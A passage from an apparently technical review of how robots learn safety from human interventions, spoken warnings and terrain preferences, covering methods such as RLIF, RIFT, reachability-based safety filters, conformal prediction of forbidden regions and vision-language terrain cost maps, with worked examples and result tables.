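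Many participants waited until the end of the movement to correct the robot. The delay did little harm here, since a block above the wrong hole does no damage. A supervisor who has learned to wait might intervene too late when the robot is carrying coffee towards a laptop.

### A penalty for every intervention

The simplest way to use the timing of an intervention is to penalise the robot whenever someone steps in. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, then trains the policy by reinforcement learning with no other reward.

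One example is a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A robot that imitates the driver learns to brake hard, when it would be better to avoid the situation. Reinforcement learning can teach the robot to avoid it by penalizing the intervention and carrying that penalty back to earlier choices. With a penalty of −1 and a discount of 0.9 per step, a choice made five steps earlier has a value of −0.59 if it always leads to the intervention, so the robot learns to prefer alternatives that don't.

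The person therefore only has to recognise bad driving, not drive well. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best of several methods that imitate the corrections, and its advantage grew as the simulated expert got worse. RLIF also trained a robot to insert parts, with a real person intervening. However, most of the simulated supervisors intervened almost every time the robot's action was worse than a reference action by more than a set amount, and real people may be much less consistent.

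### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

In 2026 Pronovost and colleagues showed why this penalty can fail even when the robot learns it perfectly. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let $p_{\text{stop}}(s,a)$ be the probability that the person stops the robot there. The intervention rate is

$$I(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, p_{\text{stop}}(s,a)$$

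The possible values of d form a many-sided solid, and I is a weighted sum of the entries of d, so the policies with the lowest intervention rate lie at a corner of the solid or fill one of its faces. If the supervisor stops every action except the best one, only the best policy has the lowest rate. If the supervisor stops only one dangerous action, a whole face of policies shares the lowest rate, and many of them are useless. For example, a coffee robot that never leaves the counter never endangers a laptop, but it also delivers no coffee.

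Their remedy, RIFT, also penalises the robot for departing from its old policy π₀. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(-p_{\text{stop}}(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

where D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ and ω sets how much that matters. The solution is the residual Q-learning that MEReQ uses, with the intervention penalty as the added reward.

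For a single choice, this again reweights the old probabilities, here by exp(−p_stop/ω). In the table, ω is 0.2, and the person always stops the arm if it goes over the laptop and never otherwise. The middle column shows a learner that uses only the penalty, which the analysis treats as starting from equal probabilities.

| Choice | Old policy | Penalty alone | Penalty and old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
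| Over the laptop | 70% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Around the laptop | 25% | 49.8% | 82% |
| Stay at the counter | 5% | 49.8% | 16% |

Both learners avoid the laptop, but only the one that uses the old policy usually delivers the coffee.

RIFT guarantees that the new policy's intervention rate is no higher than the old policy's, and is lower unless the old rate was already the minimum. The new policy must score at least as well as the old one, and the score penalizes departures from the old policy. Fewer interventions must therefore offset the penalty for any departure. A learner regularized toward randomness instead of toward the old policy has no such guarantee, and its intervention rate can rise.

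The guarantee assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and it covers only interventions, not task success or harm. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that no rule for choosing among the policies on a face is best for every true reward. In their counterexample, the old policy had learned only to avoid interventions. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT did not improve it.

A useful old policy made a large difference in simulation. The table shows how often a simulated lander succeeded when the supervisor reacted late.

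| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |

RIFT also succeeded 95% of the time when the supervisor missed 99% of the moments when it should have stopped the run. False alarms hurt performance more, because they end a run and hide what would have happened next. When almost every good run contained a false alarm, success fell to 61%, about the same as with RLIF. All the supervisors in these experiments were programs, and they intervened only with emergency stops, not corrective driving.

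If the learner treats any emergency stop as the end of the task, the stop acts as a penalty because the robot loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. In one experiment, the researchers set the explicit penalty to zero, and the lander still learned to avoid stops so strongly that it no longer tried to land. They fixed this by having the learner estimate the value of continuing from the point of the stop.

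### Interventions that come late

RIFT tolerates delay mainly by relying on its old policy, and it still attributes the error to the wrong step. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) try to identify the correct step in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. In their example, a robot veers off its path and the supervisor intervenes just before it hits a tree, so the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path.

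They assume that people intervene once the harm they have seen over the last w steps passes a threshold α. With harm written as negative reward, the condition is

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} r(s_i, a_i) < -\alpha$$

If each step of drifting has a reward of −0.1, an alert supervisor with α = 0.5 intervenes on the sixth step, and a distracted one with α = 2 on the twenty-first. After each intervention, the supervisor reports roughly how late it was, and the robot uses this to estimate α.

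The robot can then compare stretches of driving. If a supervisor with a threshold of 2 intervened in one stretch, it must have been worse than a stretch in which an equally or more alert supervisor did not intervene. If the supervisor who did not intervene was less alert, the robot draws no conclusion. A network learns from many such pairs which actions made each stretch worse. An additional training term, based on the person's own actions with random errors added, keeps the network's estimates realistic.

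Zhu and colleagues report fewer crashes in simulated driving, with no loss of performance. The network learns only after all the interventions have been collected, so it can't help during the drive that revealed the problem. Real supervisors in these trials often intervened late without meaning to. Some waited to see whether the vehicle would recover, and some took over too late to prevent a crash.

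### When real people intervene, and how well

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm on three tasks, in 24 training runs with about 200,000 steps. They trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge each moment.

People tended to intervene after the value of the robot's state had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not they intervened, which suggests that they were reacting to a stall and not to one bad action. The researchers therefore model an intervention as likely whenever $V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k})$, the progress over the last k steps, falls below a threshold. The table shows how well this model predicted interventions in held-out data.

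| Model of the supervisor | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the true rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Robot's action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The stall model was the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were false alarms. Stalling clearly explains some of people's timing, but much of it remains unexplained. The study protocol may also have contributed to the result, since it describes participants as stepping in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

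In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising an exploring robot stepped in when it stopped or failed to make progress. Experienced operators gave it more time and acted when they saw inefficiency or failure. The timing of an intervention can therefore mean different things depending on the operator's experience.

The corrections were often poor. By the reference policy's estimates, people's actions during takeovers implied a route to the goal 3.16 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took control. Depending on the participant, the human action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Participants steered with a 3D joystick, which may have made them clumsier than someone holding a real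 robot arm.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* that the quality of human interventions also varies within a task. People guiding a robot to hang up a decorative knot picked up the knot in much the same way each time but were inconsistent where the task needed precision. Their method keeps the robot close to the human action where people agree and gives it more freedom where they don't. It reached 90% success in at most half the time a leading earlier method took. But hurried people may well be inconsistent near a hazard, and the method would then give the robot more freedom where that is most dangerous.

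Q-OIL's learning rule gives a bonus to the steps the person controls, to encourage the robot to explore what the person tried. This is compatible with RLIF's penalty on the step before the takeover, but the bonus must not spread to earlier steps. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9, ordinary reinforcement learning would add 0.45 to the value of the step that caused the takeover, so the robot would learn to get into trouble so that the person would take over. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping a separate value estimate without the bonus and using it for all future steps.

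Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL had the highest success rate, and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. Q-OIL also uses a reward for completing the task, which RLIF was designed to work without, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus. The six methods ranked in the same order when the researchers replaced the people with the stall model, but the order changed with a simulated supervisor that reacts to poor actions, the kind used in most of the RLIF and RIFT experiments.

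### Reading an intervention as a sign of danger

If people often step in because a robot is stuck, but the robot treats every intervention as a warning, it will learn to avoid harmless things. For example, if someone helps an arm that has stalled beside a fruit bowl, the arm may learn to keep away from fruit bowls.

The share of interventions that concern a hazard depends on how common hazards are. Suppose that in 1,000 moments of work, a robot approaches a hazard in 10, is stalled in 100 and works normally in 890. If people intervene in 9 of the hazard moments, 40 of the stalls and 18 of the normal moments, only 9 of the 67 interventions (13%) concern a hazard.

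The robot could improve these odds by checking whether it was making progress when the person intervened. An arm heading towards a new hazard makes progress under its old reward function until someone grabs it, but a stuck arm does not. In the example, leaving out the stalls raises the share of hazards to 9 in 27, or 33%. This check is untested, and it would miss a hazard that also stalls the arm, such as a hot stove the arm is stuck against.

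Evidence about poor corrections may also mislead when safety is at stake. Teegavarapu and colleagues measure a correction's quality by the time left to reach the goal, and their pick-and-place tasks had no hazards. By that measure, a careful detour around a laptop would count as a bad correction. A robot could reasonably accept that the person had a good reason to move the arm away, yet not copy the exact path, much as StROL allows for noisy pushes.

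The absence of an intervention also doesn't show that a path is safe. RLIF gives the same reward of 0 to a safe path and to a near miss that nobody noticed, and a person who trusts the robot may stop watching closely. The supervisors in the study of delayed interventions already reported how late they had been. Also asking them whether they were avoiding something or getting the robot unstuck would take a few more seconds and address the ambiguity directly.

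## A spoken warning that changes a safety constraint

A supervisor who calls out "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape" tells the robot the reason for the correction, which the robot would have to infer if the supervisor only grabbed the controls. FLEX turns such a sentence into a new feature with a learned weight. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, instead use the sentence to forbid the robot from entering the area. Their robot keeps its reward and its planner, and a separate safety filter overrides the planner at the last moment when the robot can still stay out.

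### When a penalty can be outweighed

As the Husky example showed, a robot will cross a danger zone if the detour would reduce its reward more than the penalty would. A safety constraint rules out the crossing regardless of how much reward the robot loses by taking the detour.

A large enough penalty can have the same effect. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that there is a finite penalty on the failure set, the states the robot must never enter, above which every optimal policy avoids failure whenever it can and does the task as well as the constraint would allow. They assume that actions have predictable outcomes, that rewards are bounded and discounted, and that a robot which can no longer avoid failure will fail within a known time.

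Discounting keeps the threshold finite. If each step subtracts 1 and the discount is 0.9 per step, even an endless detour totals only −10, so an immediate penalty of more than 10 always outweighs it. If the robot instead enters the forbidden area 20 steps after the decision that made entry unavoidable, a penalty p counts for only 0.9²⁰p, or about 0.12p, at the moment of that decision, and the threshold rises to about 82. With a delay of 40 steps, it is about 677. Without discounting, as in the Husky example, no single penalty is large enough for every possible detour.

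Designers can rarely compute the threshold, and corrections may leave a weight far short of it. One push in the earlier example gave the laptop a weight of only −0.6. An enormous penalty is safe in theory, but *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, warns that large penalties can make learning erratic and the resulting behaviour too cautious. It adds that a penalty that grows smoothly with the size of the violation typically matches a constraint exactly only when its coefficient is infinite. Penalties can still work well in practice. In a benchmark cited by Massiani and colleagues, they outperformed algorithms designed to handle constraints.

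A penalty is also a poor way to express a tolerated level of risk. In a two-state example from Massiani and colleagues, the designer accepts a risky but rewarding action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the best policy always takes the action, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every frequency scores the same, so the robot has no reason to prefer 10%.

### From a sentence to a forbidden area

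Santos and colleagues' robot begins with a failure set made up of walls, furniture and other obstacles that its mapping software can detect. That software treats a rug or an exercise mat as free floor because its shape gives no reason to avoid it. When a person mentions one, a vision-language model called OWLv2 searches the camera image for anything that matches the description and draws a box around it. The robot uses its depth camera to work out which patch of ground the box covers, and adds that patch to the failure set:

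$$\hat F_{t+1} = \hat F_t \cup \text{ground area of the boxes at time } t$$

The Husky's operators had to draw danger zones on its map by hand, but here one sentence is enough. The detector receives all the instructions given so far, so a second warning does not cancel the first.

The rule can add forbidden areas but never remove them. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a spill, that patch of floor stays forbidden, and if a dog wandered through the room, the floor along its path would stay forbidden after it left.

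### When it is too late to turn away

Forbidding the taped area alone is not enough, because a robot outside it may already be moving too fast to stop in time. Suppose a robot is heading for the tape at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If it is only 1.5 metres away, it will overshoot the tape by half a metre even under full braking.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes this margin for every state. Let g(s) be the distance from state s to the failure set, with negative values inside it. The safety value V(s) is the smallest distance the robot would ever reach from s if it steered as safely as possible under the worst disturbances. It satisfies

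$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_a \min_d V(s') \Big\}$$

where a is the robot's action, d is a disturbance such as a slipping wheel, and s′ is the next state. The computer starts with V = g on a grid of states and applies the rule again and again until the values stop changing. In the braking example, V is +1 at 3 metres and −0.5 at 1.5 metres. A negative value means that the robot can no longer guarantee staying out.

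The safety filter checks V at every step. While V is above a small margin, which allows for delays, the robot follows its planner. Otherwise, it takes the action that increases V the most. If the failure set is correct and the model covers the robot's real movements, a robot that starts where V is positive never enters the forbidden area. The filter works with any planner, including a learned policy whose reward is unknown.

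The grid limits the method to simple robots. Santos and colleagues describe their robot with three numbers, two for position and one for heading. In *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) needed 3.7 hours to analyse a drone described by ten numbers, even after splitting the problem into three smaller ones.

### Restarting from the previous solution

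Each warning changes g, so the robot has to recompute V while it is moving. Santos and colleagues start from the old V instead of from g, since a new patch of forbidden floor should leave most values unchanged. Herbert and colleagues proved that this shortcut gives the exact V when the failure set grows. Adding forbidden floor can only lower the true values, and the repeated updates bring the old values down to them.

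When the failure set shrinks, for example because someone takes the tape down, the values have to rise and may get stuck too low. If they do, the result is too cautious but never unsafe.

How much time starting from the old solution saves depends on what has changed. In Herbert and colleagues' small example, enlarging the failure set took 6.0 seconds from the old solution and 6.4 seconds from scratch. Shrinking it took 9.3 seconds from the old solution and 6.0 from scratch. Their headline speedup of 1.6 times depends heavily on a case where the disturbances grew, which took 7.7 seconds from the old solution and 21.4 from scratch. Santos and colleagues do not report how long their robot would have needed from scratch.

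The proof also implies that after a new warning, the values stay too high while they fall towards the right answer. A robot that uses a half-finished update will therefore treat some states as safe even though it can no longer avoid violating the constraint from them. It is fully protected only when the computation ends.

### Two simulated rooms and a taped-off area

Santos and colleagues tested the method in two simulated homes. In one, the robot had to keep out of a home gym, a living-room corner with a floor mat and weights. In the other, it had to cross a hallway without driving over an expensive rug. They compared four versions of the planner, with and without the filter and with and without the spoken warning. The distance score is the robot's average distance from its goal during the run, so a lower score means a more efficient run.

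| Method | Kept out of gym | Distance score | Filter in control | Kept off rug | Distance score | Filter in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, no warning | No | 1.83 | – | No | 3.39 | – |
| Planner, with warning | No | Collided | – | No | 3.19 | – |
| Filter, no warning | No | 1.95 | 0% | No | 3.40 | 12% |
| Filter, with warning | Yes | 2.10 | 24% | Yes | 4.06 | 62% |

The second row is the most informative because this planner received the same warning as the filter but treated the forbidden area as a large penalty. In the hallway it slowed down, failed to find another route, and then drove over the rug to the goal. The penalty seems to have been outweighed, but the planner also ignored disturbances, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a penalty instead of a constraint.

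In the hallway, the filter was in control for 62% of the run, although a filter is supposed to intervene only occasionally. During that time, the robot was run by a controller designed for safety rather than for reaching the goal.

The researchers compared three of the methods on a real LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, leaving out the filter without a warning. Using the planner without the warning, the robot cut through the taped area and reached its goal in 17.6 seconds. Using the planner with the warning, it steered around the tape but hit other obstacles and never reached the goal. With the language-informed filter, it avoided both the tape and the other obstacles and took 26.2 seconds, 48% longer than with the planner that had no warning. Much of the extra time came from going around the tape, which any robot that respected it would have to do. The paper gives one time per method and no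 failure rate, so the trial shows that the system works on hardware but doesn't measure its reliability.

### Vague words and late warnings

The forbidden area can depend on the speaker's choice of words. When the person told the robot to avoid the "floormat and weights", the robot marked an area 0.83 times the true size. When the person said "exercise station", the marked area was 4.04 times the true size and covered most of the room. In the hallway, the marked area stayed close to the true size for all four descriptions of the rug.

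More precise wording was not necessarily safer. A ratio of 0.83 means that the failure set left out at least 17% of the real area, and the filter gives no protection there. Santos and colleagues explain that the robot ignored distant parts of each detection, which they found mattered little because it mostly relies on what it detects nearby.

The home gym tests also varied the time of the warning. The robot needed about 3 seconds after the warning to update its filter, and it could travel up to 3 metres in that time. It avoided the mat when the warning came 6 or 9 seconds into the run. When the warning came at 12 seconds, the robot was too close to stay off the mat completely, and the filter could only take it back off as fast as possible. The planner without a filter already failed when the warning came at 9 seconds.

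The real robot could halt while it recomputes, but the simulated one could not because its model had a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second. A brief halt after every warning would have little downside, and it would also keep the robot from acting on half-finished values.

### What a wrongly drawn region costs

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, measured the effect of making the forbidden area too large. Santos and colleagues' detector marks a rectangular box, which for a tree includes the gaps around it. Feng and colleagues instead combine two image-segmentation models to trace the object's outline and build a 3D model of the object as the robot moves. In simulation, they gave the robot four instructions, such as "avoid rugs" and "avoid the swimming pool", and ran each five times.

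With the boxes, the enlarged area kept the robot from reaching its goal in time in 45% of runs, compared with 5% with the traced outlines. The larger area did not make the robot safer, since it respected the instruction in 70% of runs with the boxes and in all runs with the outlines. Both versions used Feng and colleagues' own filter, so the comparison tests only perception. Each percentage comes from 20 runs, but the difference between 9 failures to reach the goal in time and 1 is convincing.

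A penalty would have made false detections less disruptive than a constraint does. Suppose the detector wrongly reports a hazard in a doorway, and the only other route is 30 metres longer. With a penalty equivalent to 20 metres of travel, the robot still uses the doorway. With a constraint, it takes the longer route, and it would give up if there were no other route. But if the hazard is real, the robot with the penalty drives into it. The right choice depends on how reliable the detector is and how bad the harm would be. A penalty is probably enough for a muddy rug, but for a staircase the constraint is worth some failed deliveries. A robot left without a route could ask the person to confirm the forbidden area before giving up.

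Feng and colleagues also widened the range of warnings the robot can obey. A language model, GPT-4o, translates each instruction into a short form that lists the type of constraint, the object, a safety distance and any speed limits. The failure set can then include speed as well as position. For "be extra careful near stairs", the robot uses, leaving out the safety distance,

$$l = \max\big(\text{distance to the stairs},\; \text{speed margin}\big)$$

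where the speed margin is how far the robot is below its limits. A state counts as a failure only if l is zero or less, so the robot may be near the stairs if it moves slowly, and may move fast elsewhere. GPT-4o produced the right form in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other 8.

The robot succeeded in 90% of runs when told to slow down near something, but in only 60% with two vaguer instructions, the one about stairs and "Fruits can fall from the trees". It never violated the vaguer instructions, and all its failures with them were timeouts. Half of these happened because the forbidden area was too large, and half because a filter kept overriding the planner.

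At each step, their filter tries out 50 possible sequences of actions, refines the best, and checks how close each would bring the robot to failure, rather than computing V for every state. This takes milliseconds, so a new constraint applies as soon as the robot has located the object. But the filter checks only a short way ahead and might miss a safe sequence, so it cannot guarantee lasting safety. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little for a slow vehicle that can always brake. On a real TurtleBot told not to go under a standing desk, the filter worked, while the box method marked so much floor as off-limits that the robot ran out of time.

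### Learning a forbidden region from stopped runs

None of these systems limits how often the forbidden area will miss something the person considers dangerous. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) provides such a limit using even simpler feedback. A person watches the robot, usually in simulation, and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The state at which the run was stopped becomes a flagged point.

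The method then forbids everything within a radius r of any flagged point. To choose r, it measures the distance from each of the N points to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and takes the k-th smallest, where

$$k = \big\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \big\rceil$$

and ε is the share of failures the user is willing to miss. For example, a person might flag four points along a corridor, at 0, 1, 3 and 10 metres. The nearest-neighbour distances are 1, 1, 2 and 7. With ε = 0.4, k is 3 and r is 2, so the forbidden stretches run from −2 to 5 metres and from 8 to 12, a total of 11 metres. With ε = 0.2, k is 4 and r is 7, and the robot has to avoid 24 metres of corridor.

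The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that relies only on ranks. If the next failure comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its distance from its nearest neighbour is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 distances. The probability that it is among the k smallest is therefore at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε. This holds for any measure of distance and any distribution of failures. A poor measure produces more false alarms but not more misses. Feldman and colleagues reduce false alarms by also considering how close a state is to those from safe runs, and the guarantee still holds.

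With N flags, the allowed miss rate ε cannot be lower than 1/(N + 1), so a rate of 10% requires at least 9 stopped runs and 5% requires at least 19. Collecting that many is reasonable in simulation but not for a hazard that has just appeared on the floor. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of flags, so the miss rate for a particular set can exceed ε.

### What the guarantee leaves out

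The guarantee does not cover how the robot responds to a warning. In a simulation with obstacles that the drone's controller had no information about, Feldman and colleagues collected 25 flagged collisions and compared several ways of using the learned region. Each percentage is based on 50 flights.

| Use of the learned region | Flights with a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Near-absolute constraint | 32% |
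| Milder penalty | 30% |
| Return towards an earlier safe flight | 14% |

The constraint did no better than the penalty. Both pushed the drone away from the places where it had crashed before, but it then crashed into obstacle corners that the region did not cover. The guarantee assumes that failures keep coming from the same source, but always avoiding the region changes that source. The best method lets the original controller fly the drone until its plan would enter the region, then steers towards a recorded flight that stayed safe.

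For the hardware trial, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, mostly because the drone flew too close to a table, through a ladder or too near a gate. They set ε to 0.05/0.52, or 0.096, to bring the overall rate of failures without a warning down to 5%. The real drone then made 30 flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. It flew higher over the table and no longer went through the ladder. The trial does not measure how much safer the drone became, because the original controller's flights in the comparison were simulated and no independent person judged the real flights.

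The method also assumes that the unsafe set does not move. If someone moves the ladder, the learned region stays where the ladder used to be, just as the FERL feature stayed behind when the laptop moved. The method can also miss kinds of failure that nobody flagged. When all the flags came from one half of the room, the share of missed failures rose steeply as more flights started in the other half. The share stayed near the 5% target when a quarter of the flags came from that other half.

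Feldman and colleagues suggest having the drone learn from camera images or from its own point of view, so that it could avoid flying under any table. In a first test, they trained a warning system on simulated camera images of a drone approaching a gate, and the miss rate stayed within the limit.

### Filters that adapt to new constraints

More recent filters handle moving objects and new constraints without recomputing reachability. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes one for robots that run vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. The filter tracks the objects in the scene, separates the task's target from the obstacles, and updates the constraints at every control step, so the space a moving obstacle has left does not stay forbidden. With *AnySafe* (2025), the user specifies a constraint by showing an image of the unwanted outcome.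 In its tests, an operator swept chocolates across a table, and the filter intervened only when the chocolates came close to the region shown in the image.

Constraints can also be stricter for some types of object than for others. In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Chen and Chandra (2026) use a vision-language model to adjust how cautious a filter is. Their robot left 0.405 metres more room for a human than for a harmless object of the same shape. The model takes 0.158 seconds on average to respond, or about nine control steps, so it runs in the background while the filter uses its latest output.

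Robot arms are harder because the grid method cannot handle so many joints. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a neural network to estimate the safety value from camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". The same trained network accepts different sentences. The table shows its results in simulation, with 50 scenes per task.

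| Task | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, with filter | Success, no filter | Success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |

The filter responded to the wording. In the block task, when the controller was set to steer the arm at an object, the arm touched the object in 26% of runs if the sentence named it and in 74% if the sentence did not. With objects that were not in the training data, collisions with the named object rose to 52%. This protection is much weaker than what a reachability computation gives, and Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter offers no guarantee.

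They also tested whether vision-language models could recognise a violation without the simulator's measurements. Eleven models were given 500 images, half of which showed the robot disturbing an object it should have avoided. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56% of the violations and correctly labelled 95% of the safe images as safe. Another model detected 86% of the violations but wrongly flagged 64% of the safe images.

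Choosing which rules apply is difficult too. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tabletop robot with a library of written safety rules. The library grows when a second model finds a hazard in the robot's plans that no rule covers. In unfamiliar scenes, the robot selected only 37% of the rules that applied. Human reviewers judged 30% of its plans safe and complete in the first of five batches of ten scenes and 50% in the last, but only 20% in two of the batches in between. The system checks plans before the robot moves and does not control its motion, so the robot would still need a filter to keep its arm away from the hazard.

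## Terrain costs and task rewards built on pretrained vision-language models

A robot that meets mud for the first time needs a feature that detects mud and a weight for that feature. The Husky relied on terrain classes that its designers had chosen in advance, and FERL learned a missing feature from a person's traces. Large vision models, trained on huge collections of images and often on their captions, provide a quicker way to get the feature. They turn any patch of an image into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers, and things that look alike or have similar descriptions usually get similar lists. Mud therefore has an embedding even if nobody ever labelled any for the robot, and only the weight is missing.

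While the filters that respond to spoken warnings use pretrained vision-language models to find an area to forbid, the systems in this section use them to compute the reward itself. Lacking a feature for a new hazard then becomes similar to having the wrong weight on an existing feature, provided that the hazard's embedding differs from those of safe things.

### One label for every tree

In *SALON*, Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2024) used a single human label to teach an all-terrain vehicle about trees. The vehicle stores the embedding of the ground under its tyres together with the measured shaking, and predicts the roughness of the ground ahead from stored examples with similar embeddings. It can't learn about trees this way because hitting one would wreck it. A person therefore clicks on one tree in an earlier image, and the system permanently stores that embedding with a high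 roughness. It then predicts high roughness for every other tree too. The vehicle also treats ground as lethal if its embedding is far from all the clusters in a reference set.

Over five laps of an off-road course, the safety driver stepped in to prevent damage three times with SALON's gentler setting, four times with its faster one, four times with a system trained offline on far more data, and 22 times with a planner that used fixed terrain classes. The hazards were real, since hitting a tree can destroy the vehicle, but they were not new, because the click came before the drive.

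### Stating how strongly one terrain is preferred

A click that marks trees as lethal leaves no room for degrees. In November 2025, *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* introduced SPACER, which lets an operator click on two patches of terrain and state how strongly one is preferred, from 0 for no preference to 1 for the strongest. SPACER treats a strength of α as a probability of (1 + α)/2 that a noisily rational person with β = 1 would choose the better terrain. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for crossing the better and the worse patch, then

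$$\frac{1+\alpha}{2} = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_1 - r_2 = \ln\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

A strength of 0.5 gives a gap of 1.10, and a strength of 0.9 gives a gap of 2.94. At a strength of 1 the gap is infinite, which would make avoiding the worse terrain a safety constraint.

The network never produces such a gap, because its training keeps costs between 0 and 1, and a gap of 1 corresponds to a preference strength of only 0.46. If the training costs stayed in that range, the training data contained no stronger preferences, although the published examples include strengths up to 1. The network's costs are also correct only up to scale. In the tests, the researchers stretched each cost map to match the true lowest and highest costs, which nobody would know in the field. An operator who wants the robot to avoid a minefield, no matter how long the detour is, would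 have to set that scale separately.

SPACER uses a frozen image encoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion to embed the overhead view and the clicked patches. A second network combines these embeddings with the stated strengths and outputs a cost map in 0.057 seconds, without retraining. This network is trained on synthetic images, which a program creates by filling random shapes with 12 terrain textures. The program assigns each terrain a random cost, so sand can have a low cost in one image and a high cost in the next. The network can predict these costs well only by using the preferences that come with each image.

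The researchers tested the cost maps on 860 images from RELLIS-3D, a set of labelled off-road scenes, with three rankings of the terrains. They compared SPACER with PACER, an earlier method that accepts the order of terrains but not the strength of a preference, and with two networks that sort pixels into fixed classes. The table shows the average cost error per pixel.

| Method | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
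|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classes, trained on RELLIS-3D | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| SPACER | 0.106 | 0.104 | 0.141 |
| PACER | 0.137 | 0.161 | 0.166 |
| Fixed classes, trained on SPACER's synthetic images | 0.300 | 0.291 | 0.295 |

SPACER did best among the methods that had not trained on these scenes. But a wrong cost for a hazard would barely change the average error, because hazards usually cover little ground. Grass made up 68% of the pixels and mud 5%. If a map's only mistake were a mud cost off by the full range of 1, its average error would be 0.05, half of SPACER's. With the first ranking, SPACER's error on mud was 0.22, twice its overall error.

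The regret of planned paths is a better test, and the researchers measured it on seven aerial maps. SPACER had the lowest regret on five, even though every competitor except PACER received the exact cost of every terrain class. PACER did better than SPACER on the other two maps, with a regret of 6.8 against SPACER's 25.5 on one of them. On the map where PACER did worst, its regret was 71.7, compared with 7.5 for SPACER.

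These tests measure preference, using rankings the researchers set themselves. They don't measure hazard discovery, because an operator has to notice a dangerous terrain before clicking on it.

*PATH* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects preferences differently, through a questionnaire about how much risk an operator likes to take. Its network predicts several cost maps for the same ground, and for cautious operators the final cost of each cell leans towards the most pessimistic predictions. In experiments with 15 operators and 225 remotely controlled drives, its paths came within 0.15 metres of cautious operators' paths and 0.17 metres of aggressive operators' paths, by the distance measure from the Husky trials. The questionnaire answers too express a preference, but a very general one, so an operator can use them to ask for more caution everywhere but not to warn about mud.

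### A ranking in words, adapted with images

SPACER needs at least one comparison from the operator before it has any guidance on prices. Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation*, start from general knowledge instead. They use a frozen vision-language model that places images and sentences in the same space, so a photograph of gravel lands near the word "gravel". Their estimator adds 16 prototypes to this space. Each prototype k has a direction μ_k and a value t_k between 0 (impassable) and 1 (easy to cross). A patch with embedding x gets the score

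$$s(x) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\,t_k, \qquad \pi_k(x) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\,\mu_k\cdot x)}{\sum_j \exp(\kappa\,\mu_j\cdot x)}$$

where κ sets how sharply the nearest prototype dominates. Suppose there are only three prototypes, near road, grass and wall, with values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and that κ is 10. A patch of dry road has similarities μ·x of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.1 to them. The road prototype then gets 96% of the weight, and the patch scores 0.89.

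Training has two stages. In the first, a language model writes rules that rank pairs of terrain descriptions, 307 in all. The system groups the descriptions into clusters, fixes a prototype at the centre of each and learns only the values and κ. It then adjusts κ for images, because their similarities to the prototypes are smaller and vary less than those of sentences. In the second stage, people compare pairs of points in real images, and both the values and the directions can change. When a person judges point B easier to cross than point A, training continues until s(B) exceeds s(A) by 0.5.

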